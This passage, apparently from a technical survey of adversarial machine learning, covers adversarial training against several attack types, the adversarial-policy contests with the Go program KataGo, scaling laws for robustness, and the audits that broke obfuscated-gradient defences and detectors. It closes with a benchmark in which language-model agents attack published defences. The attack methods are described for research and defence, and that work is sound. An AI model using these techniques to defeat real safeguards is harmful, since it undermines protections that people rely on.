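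Their experiments on real images found a milder conflict. They attacked each training image in every listed way and trained on whichever result was worst for the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 4/255 for ℓ∞ attacks, a total change of 2,000 brightness steps for ℓ1 attacks, and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels for spatial attacks.

| Trained against | Attacker may use | Accuracy under attack |
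|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 71.0% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 16.4% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 61.1% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | a mixture of both | 58.0% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 8.7% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation and shift | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 65.7% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation and shift | a mixture of both | 56.0% |

ℓ∞ training gave little protection against a type of change it didn't include, as the drop from 71.0% to 8.7% shows. Adding the missing type to the training recovered most of the loss. The network trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 still fell about five points short of the 66.2% it could have reached without any trade-off.

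Attackers can also mix types of perturbation, for example by rotating a picture slightly and using the rest of the budget for ℓ∞ noise. Each change on its own is within the limits the defender considered, but together they lowered accuracy by almost ten points, and by 21 points on MNIST, from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise helped the attacker much less. This matches another proof by Tramèr and Boneh that, for a linear classifier, such a mixture is no stronger than the better of the two attacks.

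MNIST also provides an example of the inner search failing. Networks trained separately against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks resisted them well, but a network trained on all three kept only about half its accuracy. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black, and the network had learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold. This blocks ℓ∞ attacks, which can't raise a black pixel above the threshold. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can raise a few pixels above it, but the gradient is zero until they do, so it gave the search no direction. The network therefore trained mostly on harmless examples, and gradient-free attacks later found the harmful ones.

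The computation needed for this training grows in proportion to the number of attack types. A defender also has to think of each type beforehand, and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Tramèr and Boneh fixed their attack types in advance. A defender could instead keep looking for new attacks and train against each one until none are left. The fullest test of this idea comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Here the attacker plays legal moves chosen to provoke a blunder, rather than altering an image.

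Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because the game should favour the defender. The best programs play far better than any human, the rules limit the attacker to a small set of moves each turn, and a program can become robust without getting worse at ordinary play. The researchers also had a known weakness to repair. In earlier work, an attacking program had beaten KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack works even when KataGo searches through ten million positions per move, and that one of its researchers learned to carry it out without a computer. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

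From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions with such rings. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version and raised its win rate from zero to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to recapture one, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. After the developers added both kinds of position to the training, a new attacker with a larger ring still won more than half its games.

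Tseng and colleagues next automated the contest over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained by playing the latest attacker in 18% of its games and itself in the rest. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time. After the ninth round, it could beat every earlier attacker but could not reliably beat the final one. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the defended program's computing power.

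They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutions. The table shows how each defended program did against new attackers. Its third column gives the number of search steps the defended program took per move. About 64 steps are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defended program | Attack | Search steps | Attacker's win rate |
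|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences cut most of the attackers' win rates to well below the original 97%, and the fresh attacker hardly ever won once the defended program searched more deeply. But nearly all the successful attacks were variants of the ring that the training was meant to fix. The program had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general danger, so it still lost to rings with a different size, position or set of stones inside. Those differences matter little to a human player.

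Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

The Go result doesn't carry over directly to small perturbations of images. PGD training on CIFAR-10 held up fairly well against stronger attacks that appeared later with the same budget. An attacker in Go can use any sequence of legal moves, which allows much more variety than a small ℓ∞ budget. The Go result therefore seems more relevant to changes the defender didn't list, and it suggests that a defender can spend a long time finding and fixing them one by one.

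### Aiming at most perturbations instead of the worst

A defender can also train for probabilistic robustness instead of worst-case robustness. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a classifier keeps the correct label under a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution. Zhang and colleagues designed a form of adversarial training to raise it. For each image, they run a noisy gradient search that produces a varied sample of harmful perturbations instead of the single worst one. They then give slightly less weight in the update to examples with a very high loss.

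Compared with ordinary PGD training, Zhang and colleagues' method raised a CIFAR-10 network's probabilistic robustness at the largest noise level tested from 77.0% to 80.6%, but lowered its accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. They attribute much of the benefit to the weighting, but with their settings an example with a loss of 5 gets only 0.5% less weight than one with no loss. Such a small difference seems unlikely to matter much, so the varied search may explain more of the improvement.

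The fall in worst-case accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues call "a nominal decrease", is large for security because an attacker doesn't draw perturbations at random. A classifier that fails on one perturbation in 10¹⁹¹ has almost perfect probabilistic robustness, yet an attacker with its gradient may find such a perturbation in a single step. Sutton and colleagues similarly warn that a network can look stable in every random test while nearly all its inputs are open to attack. Probabilistic robustness suits disturbances that nobody chooses better, such as sensor noise, where a defender can estimate the distribution and may accept a rare failure.

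## What does adversarial training achieve, and what does it cost?

Training against the worst perturbation that PGD can find makes a network much more robust within the stated budget. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 71% in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.71%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for the top model on RobustBench in July 2026. The newest model on the leaderboard then dated from 2024, so later networks may have done better without being listed.

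An ordinary network classifies 0.00% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. The top model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but under the same attack it gets about a quarter of all test images wrong. A better attack could raise that error rate.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255 has also risen quickly. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.61% and described it as a record. The top model in Bunzel's list reaches 62.12%, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 is only 44.78%.

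Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from more training images. Among the leading models listed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), the best one trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a robust accuracy of 57.14%. A network of the same design trained with additional images had 65.87%. Developers have since used image generators to make the extra images. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, warn that using hundreds of millions of synthetic images may make training data hard to distinguish from test data, which would make the resulting networks look more robust than they are.

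### Where the computing power goes

Bartoldson and colleagues measure training compute in forward passes, each of which computes a network's scores for one image. In ordinary training, each image takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for the weights. The backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so each image takes the equivalent of about three.

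Their adversarial training uses a loss called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's output on the altered image differs from its output on the original. With a ten-step attack, the cost per image is:

| Operation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Scores for the original image, used by the attack | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | 20 |
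| Scores for the original and altered images, used by the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

A backward pass takes half as much computation during the attack as during a weight update, because PGD needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. The total is equivalent to 27 forward passes, or nine times the computation of ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues' simpler method, which updates the weights on the altered image alone, takes the equivalent of 23 forward passes, or about 7.7 times that of ordinary training.

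Larger networks and more images multiply this cost. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For their best model, Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million synthetic ones, used some of them more than once and mixed in real images, for a total of 500 million training samples. The network had 366 million weights. They found that their training runs took about

7,822 × number of weights × number of training samples

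arithmetic operations, which gives 1.4 × 10²¹ for this model. Their estimate for Llama 7B, a language model from Meta, is only about 28 times as high, at 4 × 10²². The CIFAR-10 network just sorts tiny pictures into ten classes.

Some earlier training runs used computation inefficiently. The 2023 record holder had 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%.

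### What more computing power would buy

To forecast how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources used to train it. They trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. For a network with N weights trained on D images, the predicted loss under attack is

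L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it sets a floor. A separate fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

For the paper's best model, with an FID of about 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum, 0.695, converts to an accuracy of 73.6%. This is very close to the 73.71% measured with AutoAttack, but the formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher.

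Because the exponents are small, halving the first two terms would take about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images, or about 370 times as much computation, and would raise accuracy by only five points, to 79%. Perfect synthetic images would raise accuracy to about 78% without a larger network or more images.

Even with unlimited weights and images, accuracy would level off at about 84% with the current generator and 90% with a perfect one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching roughly human-level robustness would take 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. According to the formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images.

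These forecasts are based on runs of at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10³⁰ is billions of times beyond the data. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect images, which would put the plateau at about 87%.

Debenedetti and colleagues had made a more pessimistic forecast a few months earlier. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, losses, training lengths and numbers of attack steps, using at most one million synthetic images. In their fit, the best robust accuracy grows as computation raised to the power 0.01. Ten times as much computation would raise their best result from 60.1% to only 61.5%.

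At that rate, reaching 73.71% would take hundreds of millions of times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached it with perhaps 35 times as much as the largest runs in the earlier study, partly because they used 300 times as many synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that accuracy rose faster with computation when they added synthetic images. Their forecast of accuracy therefore seems reasonable when the number of images is fixed but far too low when it grows along with computation. Their version of one published recipe also reached only 59.92% robust accuracy, compared with the reported 63.58%, and they could not find the reason.

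Later results provide little evidence about the plateau. The model that reached 75.28% has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, and its paper's title describes a method applied after training, so the extra 1.6 points probably didn't come from scale. The lack of any large jump since 2024 fits their forecast of slow growth, but we would also expect it if nobody had paid for a much larger training run.

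### Altered images that people get wrong too

A budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change an image's true label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000 in the test set, that fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as low or high.

The three people labelled the 2,629 altered images correctly about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 did so 44% of the time. If people got all the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%. Each person did at least 21% better on the original versions of the 2,629 images, so the perturbations had made the images harder for people too.

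The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. One altered horse, for example, looked like a dog. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

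So part of the gap between 74% and 100% comes from a fault in the test, which counts a network as wrong for giving the label a person would give. The 727 images are about 7% of the test set, so they account for most, but not all, of the 10% that people missed.

The human score of 90.46% is very close to the scaling law's plateau of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for both numbers, but they measure different things. The plateau is a forecast for networks facing attacks designed against them. The people saw images designed to fool a network, and nobody searched for perturbations that would fool them. With only three participants, all from the team that made the forecast, the match could easily be a coincidence. The evidence that some altered images are invalid is stronger, since anyone can check it by looking at the pictures.

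The attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. After the ten-step training attack, the horse looked like something between a horse and a dog, but the network was still trained to label it "horse".

### Cheaper ways to train

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack, so researchers have tried to shorten it. Free adversarial training computes the gradients for both the weights and the image in a single backward pass. It updates the weights and the perturbation together, then repeats this several times on the same batch, so the perturbation takes several steps, as in PGD, without separate backward passes.

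Single-step training replaces PGD with FGSM. By Bartoldson and colleagues' counting method, this takes about five forward passes per image instead of 23. Many versions start from a random point within the budget. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and, as *SORA* (2026) explains, doesn't clip the final perturbation to the budget.

Pan and Yao trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, with more than 20 methods and no extra images. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

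| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 min |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 min |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 min |

The second row uses a running average of the weights during training, which added six points of robust accuracy for about one extra minute. Pan and Yao also used this averaging with the fast methods, so it is fairer to compare those methods with the second row. Free training is 3.6 times as fast as the method in that row but loses six points of robust accuracy. LIET, a single-step method, is 2.7 times as fast and loses half a point. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, but they have released the code for all the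 methods, so others can check the comparison.

Robust accuracy also varies more between runs with some of the fast methods. Its standard deviation was 5.33 points for FGSM with a random start, compared with 0.15 for PGD with averaged weights. For ELLE, another fast method, it was 25 points around an average of 32%. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures.

### Catastrophic overfitting

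A run that ends near 3% accuracy under PGD has probably suffered catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure that mostly affects single-step training. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), the network loses nearly all its robustness to PGD while its accuracy under FGSM rises. The developer may not notice, because training uses only FGSM.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a failure. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Most of the fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Between two checks 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

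The FGSM step had stopped pointing towards damaging perturbations. Its direction was similar to PGD's just before the failure, with a cosine of 0.82 between them, but the cosine was 0.00 afterwards. The network was by then training on altered images that didn't fool it, which amounts to ordinary training. Even a short PGD attack could miss the problem. An attack with three small steps measured robust accuracy at 86%, although one with ten steps broke the network.

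Training doesn't correct the failure because losing robustness barely changes the training loss, so the gradient hardly pushes the weights back. Pan compared the network's current weights with their running average, which stayed robust throughout the failure, and tested mixtures of the two. After the failure, going from the average to the current weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three-quarters of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift away from the robust region more or less by chance.

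*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead explains the failure by comparing it to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data and the network learns to respond to that pattern rather than the picture. In this account, the FGSM perturbation becomes the pattern. The two explanations may be compatible, since one describes how the weights move and the other describes what the network learns.

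Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy against PGD attacks on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Pan's single-step method failed in two of four runs without this rule and in none of four with it. With the rule, robust accuracy averaged 50.45%, almost the same as that of PGD training with averaged weights, which took about twice as long.

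The evidence for the rule is thin, because only one of the four runs triggered it. That run ended at 50.61%. When Pan repeated it with a threshold of ten points, the reset came one epoch later. The average had also deteriorated by then, and the run ended at 7.94%. Pan calculates that four runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The rule also can't fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

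Random starts, an earlier remedy, prevent catastrophic overfitting only at some perturbation budgets. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that random starts can work, and their network has a robust accuracy of 43.21% on RobustBench, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). But in tests reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) with a budget of 12/255, FGSM training ended with a robust accuracy of 0.00% with or without random starts, while N-FGSM kept 30%. FGSM's clean accuracy was 62% with random starts and 80% without.

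### Robust overfitting

PGD training can lead to a problem called robust overfitting. Late in training, the network keeps improving on altered versions of its training images while its robust accuracy on test images falls. Ordinary training doesn't show this decline. A common remedy is early stopping, in which the developer keeps the version of the network that was most accurate under attack on held-out images.

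Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced the decline in robust test accuracy to the hardest training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by average loss under attack during training, then trained networks on 10,000 images at a time. Robust test accuracy declined with a random 10,000 images but not with the easiest 10,000. PGD training failed with the hardest 10,000.

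Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on the whole set. The network fitted the easy images first. Its loss on the hardest ones fell fastest late in training, just as its error on attacked test images began to rise. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so a network could fit them only by memorising them. They also prove that fitting harder images requires a more sensitive network, with a larger Lipschitz constant, and that the effect grows with the budget.

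But networks trained on more of the hard images did better, provided that training stopped early, so leaving those images out doesn't solve the problem. Early stopping doesn't capture all the available gain. Pan and Yao used it to select the best version of every network, and averaging the weights still added six points to PGD training. Hundreds of millions of synthetic images probably help for a related reason, since a network that sees most images only once or twice has little chance to memorise them.

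### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without the figure for a comparable ordinary network. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used the figure for a similar one. The fourth column excludes these models.

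| Test | Robust models | Loss against same or similar architecture | Loss against same architecture only | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The robust CIFAR-10 models lose 7.6 points of accuracy on unaltered images. They misclassify 12.5% of them, about two and a half times the error rate of ordinary networks of the same kind, which is about 5%.

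The averages mix old and new models, and newer ones tend to lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, less than six points below the best ordinary model. However, about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 trained on extra data, which would probably have improved their ordinary counterparts too, so the comparison may understate the loss. None of the 184 models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary counterpart beat that counterpart's clean accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Whether some loss is unavoidable is a separate, theoretical question.

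These figures can improve Raff and colleagues' estimate of when a robust model is worth using, which assumed that the model is as accurate on attacks as on normal inputs. The average robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 is 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary model, and it labels 53.4% of images correctly under attack. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the ordinary model fails on all of them, the robust model is the better choice only when a successful attack does at least 14 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. This estimate leaves out the cost of training and assumes that attackers stay within the 8/255 limit.

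## Why have most other defences been broken?

Adversarial training changes a network's weights until its sensitive directions do less harm. Researchers have proposed many other defences, most of them cheaper, which add a step before or after the network or alter how it computes its answer. Few have lasted. According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, later analysis has shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Most proposals belong to one of six families:

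| Family | What the defence does | Intended effect on the sensitive directions |
|---|---|---|
| Input cleaning | Compresses, crops or smooths the picture, or rounds its values | Removes the perturbation before it reaches the network |
| Purification | Uses an image generator to redraw the picture | Moves the picture back towards ordinary ones |
| Detection | Rejects pictures that look altered | Leaves the directions alone but turns away pictures moved along them |
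| Defensive distillation | Trains the network on another network's probabilities instead of plain labels | Flattens the scores along them |
| Randomisation | Adds noise, resizes the picture or switches off units at random | Makes them unpredictable |
| Ensembles | Combine several networks | Cancel the directions that the networks don't share |

Apart from detectors, which have a different weakness, broken defences usually hide the gradient without removing the sensitive direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls such gradients obfuscated. Attacks like PGD then have no useful gradient to follow, so they fail to find adversarial examples that still exist within the perturbation budget.

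### How a hidden gradient defeats PGD

The linear classifier from the earlier example has 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If the correct class leads by 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the score by 0.96, which is enough to change the label.

Suppose the defender rounds every value (0 to 255) to the nearest multiple of 10 before the picture reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it starts. A random start doesn't help, because the effects of random changes nearly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.01. An evaluator who relied on PGD would record the picture as safe.

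But the adversarial example still exists. Raising a value by 8 steps raises the rounded value by 10 steps in eight cases out of ten and leaves it unchanged in the other two. The average increase is 8 steps, the same as without rounding, so the full perturbation still moves the score by about 0.96.

Noise can hide the gradient too. Suppose the classifier adds a random ripple to its score on each run instead of rounding. The ripple is too low to change the label but steep enough to add an error to every slope. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the true slope, so a gradient computed from one run has the correct sign for only 54% of the values. A full-sized step along it moves the score by about 0.08, far less than the 0.5 needed.

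### Two ways around it

Athalye and colleagues get past a blocked step with a smooth stand-in. The attacker runs the defended classifier as it is to compute the scores, but replaces the blocked step g with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. If g returns something close to its input, as rounding does, the stand-in can simply return the input unchanged:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x).

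In the rounding example, this recovers the original weights, and a single step finds the adversarial example. For most real defences the gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The attack uses the stand-in only to compute the gradient, and still uses g to compute the scores. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for the scores as well, the attack worked much less well on some defences and failed on others.

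An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the gradient over many runs, each with fresh randomness. Eykholt and colleagues used the same idea to make stickers work from many viewpoints. In the ripple example, the average of 100 gradients has the correct sign for 84% of the values, and a full-sized step along it moves the score by about 0.66.

Purification can hide the gradient in a third way, by redrawing the picture in a long series of steps. The gradient has to pass back through all of them, and it may shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. Attackers can often get around this by replacing the whole series with a stand-in when they compute the gradient. They can also search only among pictures that the purifier would leave unchanged.

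Defensive distillation hid the gradient by inflating the network's scores. During training, the developer divides the scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities, then drops the division when the network goes into use. The scores become so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, as in the model that Croce and Hein had to rescale. Distillation appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but in 2016 Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores instead of the probabilities, and their attack succeeded every time.

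### What the audits found

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors. At that time, almost nobody tested a new defence against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), about a third of new defences were tested this way in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020.

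Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the reported figure.

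Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using existing techniques, although nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The original tests had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or stopped it too soon. For example, one ensemble had a reported accuracy of 48.4% against attacks with a small perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size of the original PGD attack cut this to 26%, and running it for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different one reduced the accuracy to zero.

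The table shows some results from the 2018 and 2020 audits, all for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the auditors' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | 46% | 9% |
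| ME-Net, which drops pixels at random and rebuilds the picture | 35% | 15% |
| Error-correcting codes, an ensemble | 57% | under 5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |

The k-Winners-Take-All defence hides the gradient on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which outputs survive, so the score changes abruptly and the gradient is valid only over a very small distance. To attack it, Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random perturbations per step to estimate how the score changed over a longer distance.

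Another defence randomly resized and padded the picture. Its creators had called an attack on all the possible versions "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over a sample of those versions instead, and their attack cut the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0.0%.

Hiding the gradient can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. When the gradient is hidden, the developer's own attack can't find damaging perturbations, so the network trains on weak examples.

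### Why detectors fail

A detector usually looks for traces that known attacks leave. One of the thirteen defences added random noise to each picture and rejected the picture if the scores shifted unusually. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops very close to the decision boundary, so noise easily changes its examples' labels. PGD keeps raising the loss, so the network becomes unusually confident in the wrong label. The detector looked for both signs, and its creators reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

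An adversarial example doesn't have to show either of the signs the detector looks for. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary picture from another class and altered the target picture until the network gave the two nearly the same scores. The detector caught at most 17% of these altered pictures. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, though it still rejected some ordinary pictures by mistake.

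One complaint is that even simple detectors catch nearly all attacks with a budget of 8/255, but those attacks make no effort to avoid the detectors. The same may be true of the FGSM and PGD examples that a classifier recognised among Alatawi's network records.

Combining detectors or other defences doesn't seem to help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations, including a set of recently proposed detectors, and found that they were not significantly harder to fool than their individual components. Some adversarial examples that fooled one defence also fooled others.

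Detectors can do better if they are robust. One of the thirteen defences used a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class. In one version, the new attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. The remaining 37% is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves, and probably comes from the detectors' own adversarial training.

### Newer defences, old faults

In 2024 "Ensemble everything everywhere" described a defence that seemed to be an exception. The defence makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise, and combines predictions from several layers of one network. The paper reported a robust accuracy of up to 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record at the time, and the basic method needed no adversarial training. An unlimited attack from a blank image towards "cat" produced an image with catlike features. Robust networks often show this property,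 so it suggested that the gradients were sound.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and attacked it using 100 test images and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
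| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a simplified copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Of the changes that improved on AutoAttack, attacking a simplified copy of the defence lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy the most. The defence combines its layers by adjusting their scores and taking the third-highest one for each class. The copy takes a plain average instead, which gives a much more useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the copy and then tested them on the real defence. The drop in accuracy showed that the defence was sensitive in much the same directions as the copy, and that gradients that looked like cats were poor evidence of robustness.

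A bug in the first version of the attackers' report allowed perturbations ten times as large as the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found it. In the corrected version, one program saves the finished pictures and a separate one checks them against the original defence.

Sabre, a defence published in 2024, filters and reconstructs each picture. Carlini broke it the same year by fixing one line of code, according to the title of a paper listed in Gwern Branwen's *'adversarial examples' directory*.

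Many newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add random noise to a picture and then remove it over many steps. Both the randomness and the long series of steps can hide the gradient. The three audits came too early to cover these purifiers. The purifiers' robustness was still under review in 2024, when the paper *DiffHammer*, cited in *Auto-ART*, set out to rethink it.

### Can AI agents break defences on their own?

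Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one has to be designed for a particular defence. They had fixed tools such as AutoAttack in mind, not a language model that can read a defence's code and write its own attack.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. It contains 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to alter the pictures without exceeding the usual limit on how much each can change. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

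General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single FGSM step, and extends the attack to PGD. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. The usual obstacle at the second stage was an operation in the defence that had no gradient and no obvious differentiable substitute.

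In the final version of the paper, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report these success rates:

| Agent | Real defences | Simplified defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| All agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The gap between the two columns suggests that messy research code was a bigger obstacle than the defences themselves. In the earlier version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that the old library didn't have. So the 63% of real defences that survived may not be robust. A successful attack isn't always conclusive either, because some implementations may be simpler or less well tuned than the original defences.

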